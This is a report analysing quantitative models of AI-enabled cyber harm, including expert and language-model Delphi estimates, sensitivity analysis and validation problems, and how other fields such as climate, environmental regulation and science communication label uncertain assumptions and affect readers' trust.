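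The benchmarks measure the AI's abilities, but no dataset connects a score to the number or success of real attacks, so that connection comes entirely from expert judgement. For each input to the risk model, the experts considered a series of benchmark tasks and estimated the input's value if each task in turn were the hardest the AI could solve. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The modellers encouraged the experts to think about what else such an AI could probably do.

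Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The panel then discussed the answers in an online workshop moderated by superforecasters, and the experts answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, learn how the others reasoned, and revise.

Collecting expert estimates is slow. The modellers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. With ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, all for a single scenario. The modellers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates for all nine scenarios, including the one the panel covered, in the roles of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst.

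Some of the links between the benchmarks and the model's estimates are weak even in principle. The model uses Cybench scores to estimate how often victims pay, although neither benchmark tests persuasion. The rationale is that Cybench's cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt data. Many of the experts found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to this step. The study acknowledges that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

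### The estimates and their ranges

The table gives the most likely values for small-business ransomware, with 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The first column is the modellers' baseline, and the other two come from the language model.

| Input | No AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
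| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total yearly harm | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The $102 million comes from simply multiplying best guesses together, so it is not directly comparable with the two simulated totals beside it. Those totals can be compared with each other, and the most likely harm roughly doubles from the best AI of 2025 to one that solves the hardest tasks. But for the 2025 AI alone, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

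The best AI of 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. It lowered expected harm in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. The language model's written explanation was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which has nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more even ones. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

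(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The mean is 13.5 for values of 1, 10 and 40, and 10 for values of 5, 10 and 15. Moving from the first range to the second would lower expected harm by about a quarter, even though the best guess is still 10. A reader who saw only the headline result could mistake a difference in how two sources set their ranges for a finding about espionage.

### How far the experts disagreed

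The panel's answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some thought it would, by supplying technical skill. Others thought the real barriers were reputation and trust among criminals, which AI doesn't provide.

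Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

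Breaking a scenario into steps is meant to make each question easier, but it also creates more chances for misunderstanding. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about these models, one of the modellers writes that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. The modeller worries that broader questions would be worse, because the experts would picture different scenarios without realising it.

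Other studies have asked experts to estimate a whole risk at once. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This also connects a test result to a real-world risk, but in one step, so a reader can't tell which part of the path to an epidemic the experts thought AI would make easier. Broader questions also suit larger panels, such as the 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

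### Language models in place of experts

The case for simulated experts is mostly practical. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they are cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with changing threats, and reproducible enough to audit. It also argues that there is "reason for cautious optimism" about their accuracy, since language models have shown some calibration on forecasting tasks.

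The cyber study can compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts in only one scenario, small-business ransomware. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when the risk model multiplies its inputs. The experts predicted much larger increases in total harm than the language model did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

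Murray and colleagues describe the comparison as tentatively promising. That is fair for the probabilities, but the two sources' estimates differ most on total harm, which the model is meant to estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on the language model alone, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these results may be systematically too low.

The five simulated specialists' answers varied less than the people's. This may be because the evidence supports a narrow range, or because all five were the same language model with different instructions. For some inputs, the model predicted a smaller effect from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The people's answers rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because they had seen all the tasks side by side.

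Before using the language model on a large scale, the modellers ran several tests of its estimates. The estimates tracked the difficulty of Cybench tasks, generally rose with AI ability, and changed sensibly when the modellers varied the attackers' skill or the victims' defences. They also closely matched those of one group of human experts, though this is limited reassurance because a second group answered differently. The tests are useful checks of coherence, but none of them compares an estimate of AI's effect with an observed effect.

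### What the sensitivity analysis leaves out

The study measures how much the distribution of total harm changes when one of the four main inputs becomes known. All four contribute about equally to the uncertainty. A separate calculation divides AI's effect among the same inputs. The input that contributes most to this effect varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker.

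Neither analysis treats the source of the estimates as an input. In the only scenario that allows a comparison, replacing the human experts with a language model changed the predicted increase by up to a factor of ten or more. The analyses also leave out the choice of benchmark, the ranking of its tasks and the rule that converts five solved tasks to level 14.

Each run of the simulation uses only one expert's answers. This avoids mixing optimists' answers with pessimists', which lowered the results of Bates's survey. But the model treats the inputs as independent. If attacks became more likely to succeed, more gangs would probably attempt them, and expected harm would be higher than the simulation's estimate. In the same LessWrong discussion, the modeller replies that representing such links would require experts to estimate more numbers, and doubts that the benefit would justify the extra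 work.

The model also leaves out some things that would lower the harm. It assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, so the safeguards in commercial systems have no effect, and that defenders do not use AI to respond.

### Checking a prediction against yearly harm

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose checking models against yearly records of cybercrime damage. If a model predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold and consistent yearly data show no effect, this is strong evidence against the model, and the modellers should review its estimates and the variables it includes. Murray and colleagues contrast the tenfold prediction with a forecast of a "significant" increase, which is much harder to prove wrong.

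The proposal is good, but several things could defeat it, starting with scale. A tenfold rise in the small-business scenario would add about $0.9 billion a year, which is less than 1% of total cybercrime damage, estimated at hundreds of billions. Looking only at ransoms helps somewhat, because tenfold growth would add roughly $190 million to a reported total of $813 million. But the average payment in one large survey more than doubled in one year and halved in another, and nobody attributed those swings to AI.

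The scenarios are also hard to test because victims often keep attacks quiet, attackers publish little about their failures, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. A proper test would need consistent figures for one kind of attacker and one kind of victim, and the modellers could not find such figures even for the baseline.

Even with good data, the cause of a change in attacks would be unclear. The methodology paper notes that AI and the threat statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute such a change to a particular level of AI ability. Police operations also disrupt gangs, and companies improve their defences. If damage stayed flat, someone defending the model could argue that safeguards had kept criminals from using the AI, or that their targets had adapted, since the prediction assumed neither. The check would be meaningful only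 if the modellers stated in advance which of these explanations they would accept and how they would measure them.

Finally, many of the predicted increases are smaller than tenfold. The language model's most likely figure for harm only doubles between the two levels of AI, and the harm in almost any year would fall within a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human panel predicted larger increases, which would be easier to refute, so good harm data might at least show which source to trust.

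The modellers also suggest narrower tests, such as registering predictions before an uplift study, in which people attempt the same tasks with and without AI. This would isolate AI's effect, though researchers can't run such a study on real state espionage or on AI that does not exist yet. One of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which they think security companies should be able to see. The rise that the language model estimates for small-business ransomware would be harder to see, because it goes from a baseline of 200 attempts to only about 250, well within the baseline's range of 75 to 500.

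### What regulators and developers ask for

The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what those methods are. The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, shares three authors with the cyber study. California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also call for risk assessments but leave most of the method unspecified.

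AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, and the developer adds safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has crossed one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which should be expressed in terms of likelihood and harm. American aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

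Jackson and colleagues explain that the comparison with older industries is limited because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, while nobody can list in advance all the ways general-purpose AI can fail in open-ended settings. They also consider it difficult to get well-calibrated expert estimates for the networks of probabilities these models use. A simulated panel makes the estimates cheaper but doesn't address either problem.

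The strongest argument for this approach comes from nuclear safety. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the first large study of reactor risk drew intense criticism in 1975, and the American regulator rejected part of it in 1979. The study still helped because it let reviewers challenge specific data, assumptions and error ranges. The cyber study allows the same scrutiny, since anyone who doubts its figure of 10 gangs can see which fraction to dispute.

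The models are therefore useful for finding disagreements well before they can be used to enforce a limit. Suppose a regulator allowed at most $1 billion of expected yearly harm from small-business ransomware. With the best AI of 2025, the language model's most likely figure is about a tenth of that limit, but its 95th percentile is well above it. Whether the risk fell within the limit would depend on which figure the regulator chose and on whether people or a language model supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and recommend them for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first.

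## How other fields label assumptions, and what labels do to readers' trust

Environmental and climate agencies have relied on partly guessed numbers for decades, and some have developed standard labels for the guesses. More recently, psychologists have tested how readers react to such labels.

### Scoring the evidence behind a number

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP, a system for reporting numbers that inform policy. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the number's statistical range. The Dutch environmental agency PBL describes assessment as an expert judgement of the number's reliability and pedigree as a systematic evaluation of how the number was produced.

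Assessors score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, using a written description of each score. The table shows the descriptions for 0 and 4 in a widely used version. The last column gives illustrative scores for the assumption, in the AI 2027 timelines model as of April 2025, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 0 | The 10% |
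|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Exact measure of the thing of interest | No clear relation to it | 2 |
| Empirical basis | Large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation | 1 |
| Theory | Well-established theory | Crude speculation | 1 |
| Method | Best available practice | No discernible rigour | 0 |
| Validation | Compared with independent measurements | None | 0 |

The proxy gets a 2 because time horizons track coding ability only on self-contained tasks. The data and the theory each get a 1 because they supported acceleration in general, but not this value or this curve. The zeros reflect a value picked by intuition and a curve that nobody had checked against past horizons. The full label would read:

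10% less time per doubling of the 80% horizon; no range given; low reliability; pedigree 4 out of 20

Another assessor could easily score several of these a point higher or lower, so NUSAP users normally ask a group of experts to do the scoring. The 4.5-month doubling time in the same model would score higher because it was based on three fitted trends.

The label still doesn't show how much the number affects the forecast. NUSAP users show this with a diagram that plots each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. Inputs with a weak pedigree and a strong influence need attention first. The 10% is one of them, since replacing it with 5% would add 14 months to the wait Lifland forecasts.

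Scoring a parameter can also miss a problem with the equation that uses it. After titotal's fit gave 8.38%, an assessor could reasonably have raised the 10% figure's score for empirical basis, even though the equation remained doubtful. PBL notes that most published pedigree assessments cover inputs and parameters. Assessors can also score a model's structural assumptions. In AI 2027, the shape of the curve needed a label at least as much as the 10% figure did.

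### Separate scales for confidence and likelihood

A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance may have excellent evidence, as with a coin toss, or almost none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to distinguish these cases. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version the panel adopted for its 2013–2014 reports.

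The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, it reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how much the evidence and experts agree. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to seven phrases.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
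| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On these scales, Lifland's original 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be "about as likely as not", probably with low confidence. A reader would then know that the 55% could change a lot with new evidence or a corrected equation, as it did.

The confidence and likelihood scales have been hard to use. The panel's 2007 report defined confidence as the chance of being correct, with "very high" meaning at least 9 in 10, which made it look like a second likelihood scale. Later guidance made confidence purely qualitative, but author teams still combined the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how.

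David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood phrases in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meanings. An AI forecaster who writes "likely" should therefore also give the probability as a number.

### Declared defaults in American regulation

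The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often has to set a safe dose for people using only animal data. It commonly takes the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divides it by 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again, in case some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.05. Both 10s are *default assumptions*, which assessors use unless they have good evidence for a different number for the chemical.

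The National Research Council's 1983 report on risk assessment, known as the Red Book, recommended written guidelines for such choices. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recounts that the Red Book and its successors also stressed the conceptual difference between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. In 1994 a follow-up committee asked the EPA to explicitly identify each default it used.

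The council's 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, kept the Red Book's overall approach, according to the National Academies. It also called for clear standards on how much evidence justifies departing from a default, and for EPA to state its hidden defaults. For example, leaving an untested chemical out of an assessment in effect treats it as harmless. AI forecasts have hidden defaults too. Leaving the supply of training data out of a model amounts to assuming there will be enough.

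Risk analysts disagree about how firm defaults should be. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, describes one camp that wants defaults set by policy, biased towards protecting health and hard to replace, and another that wants them based on science and professional consensus. AI forecasters would face the same dispute if they agreed on a default training requirement. A shared default would make forecasts easier to compare, but it could also give one group's guess an official status that would make it hard to replace, even with later evidence.

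### Auditing the model and explaining the reasoning

Labels depend on the modeller noticing an assumption in the first place. *Sensitivity auditing*, which Saltelli and several co-authors developed, has an outsider look for the ones the modeller missed. It extends sensitivity analysis to the whole process of producing a number, and has seven rules:

1. Check whether the model serves mainly as rhetoric, for instance by being more complicated than its evidence justifies.
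2. Hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainties that somebody has inflated or played down.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for others to check.
6. Ask whether the model addresses the right question, as well as whether its sums are right.
7. Vary the inputs together, not one at a time.

In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues turn the approach into a practical checklist. Saltelli and Funtowicz's essay *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that models used for policy must meet strict transparency standards or risk losing legitimacy.

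Critics of AI forecasts have already done some of this work without using the name. For example, they found the hidden automation curve in Davidson's code and the faulty progress multiplier in the AI 2027 model.

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith wrote their reports, has its own guidance, *Reasoning transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017). It recommends opening with a summary that links to the details, showing which considerations matter most to the conclusions, and stating how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. Muehlhauser complains that scientific papers often give little idea of their authors' confidence, or cite a book for a specific claim without giving a page number.

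This is easier to adopt than NUSAP, and its influence shows in Cotra's remarks on which components she had researched least. But it has no common scale, so although Cotra's "massive room for judgment" and Davidson's "hacky assumptions" are both candid, a reader can't tell from the wording which input is weaker.

### How ranges and hedges affect trust

Forecasters may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

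In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

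The table shows pooled effects from the four online experiments, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had no detectable effect on readers' trust in the source. On the BBC site, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but did not detectably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

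Unlike unemployment figures, AI forecasts concern the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, included a forecast in one of their experiments. They told British participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Across the forecast and a matching figure for the past week, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number, but a vague verbal statement of uncertainty again lowered it. Neither affected trust in the source. However, a forecast for next week is much easier to check than an AI forecast for 2035.

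Reviews of the wider literature find that communicating uncertainty has mostly small effects. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found effects of 0.15 standard deviations or less. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, which covers 48 experiments, found that most negative results came from studies that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. Publishing the spread of expert opinion on AI risk, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith's report, also presents uncertainty as disagreement, so it may carry the same risk.

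### Labels for weak evidence

A range shows how uncertain a number is, while a label such as "guess" describes the evidence behind it. Readers react more strongly to information about the evidence. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 1,191 Americans an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. Different versions described the quality of the evidence as "high", described it as "low", or didn't mention it.

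| Label | Trust in the information (1 to 7) | Perceived effectiveness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The difference between "high" and no label was not statistically significant, so people treated unlabelled evidence roughly as if it were good. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in three British experiments with 6,489 participants. A "low" label also made people less willing to base decisions on the number. Saying the quality could be high or low had much the same effect as calling it low, and adding a reason for the label made no clear difference.

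If readers of AI forecasts behave the same way, they will trust a forecaster who labels an input as a guess somewhat less than one who makes the same guess without saying so. If a forecaster labels only the worst inputs, readers may assume that the others are sound. A convention of labelling every input would reduce both problems.

### Trust and warranted trust

Losing readers' trust in a number is harmful only if the number deserved that trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust, which the audience gives, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the communicator. People can trust a communicator more or less than they should.

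The "low" label in the eye-protection experiment was accurate, because the infographic came from a medical journal's review that had rated the evidence as low. By the review's standard, readers who saw no label trusted the information too much. The label lowered trust only a little, leaving the average just above the midpoint of the scale. Nobody knows how large the drop should have been, because the experiment had no measure of the correct amount of trust. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people who were better with numbers distinguished more sharply between the two labels.

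Trust ratings also don't measure how much a message influences people. In one of Kerr and colleagues' experiments, participants read either a persuasive text about nuclear power or a balanced one that disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers of the persuasive text rated it less trustworthy but supported nuclear power more strongly than readers of the balanced text did. A confident AI scenario could likewise change people's plans more than a carefully labelled model does, even if readers trust the model more.

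Prior beliefs may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty in migration figures. In the study of persuasive and balanced texts, the balanced version gained the most trust among people who started out sceptical. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected disclosing uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supports what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, they report that consistency with prior beliefs matters.

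### Disclaimers that go unread or lend authority

One objection to labels is that readers ignore them. People who cite GATE's date of 2034 tend to leave out its conditions, and experiments show that some cues have little effect even when they are next to the number. Adding the word "estimated" to an unemployment figure did not make people see it as less certain. When van der Bles and colleagues made a range four times as wide, people did not perceive significantly more uncertainty. If that holds for AI forecasts, readers may notice that a date has a range without taking in whether it spans five years or fifty. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* reports a trial of texts about a drug, in which wordings that expressed different degrees of uncertainty made no significant difference to how effective people thought the drug was.

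Expert readers may pay more attention to a concrete fact than to a label about procedure. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports that people with doctorates had much more confidence in studies with large samples (70 on average) than in those with small ones (43). Learning that researchers had registered their plans in advance made little difference (58 against 55). In an AI forecast, "one person's guess, no data" may therefore affect expert readers' trust more than "see our statement on model uncertainty".

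A disclaimer could also make a weak model look more credible than it is, because admitting limits seems honest. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news stories about cancer research and rated scientists who acknowledged the limits of their own study as more trustworthy, and no less expert. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. These results make the effect plausible, but they don't show that a disclaimer can make readers trust a bad model more than a good one. A general admission of limits may make a model's makers seem honest, but the "low quality" experiments suggest that labelling a particular number gives readers a reason to discount it.

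Sliders avoid part of this problem because readers can see the date change when they adjust a doubtful input. The experiments used texts and infographics, so they provide no direct evidence on whether sliders help people judge how much to trust a forecast.

Publishing a range can also protect a forecaster when the result is worse than the estimate. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety, with or without a range. They then reported a result at the bad end of that range. People who had seen a range for effectiveness remained more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The effect for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant.

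That protection is fair when the range comes from data. But a forecaster can get it just as easily by assuming a very wide range that few later results could contradict. The range therefore needs a label too, showing whether it came from measurements, a poll or the forecaster's own judgement.
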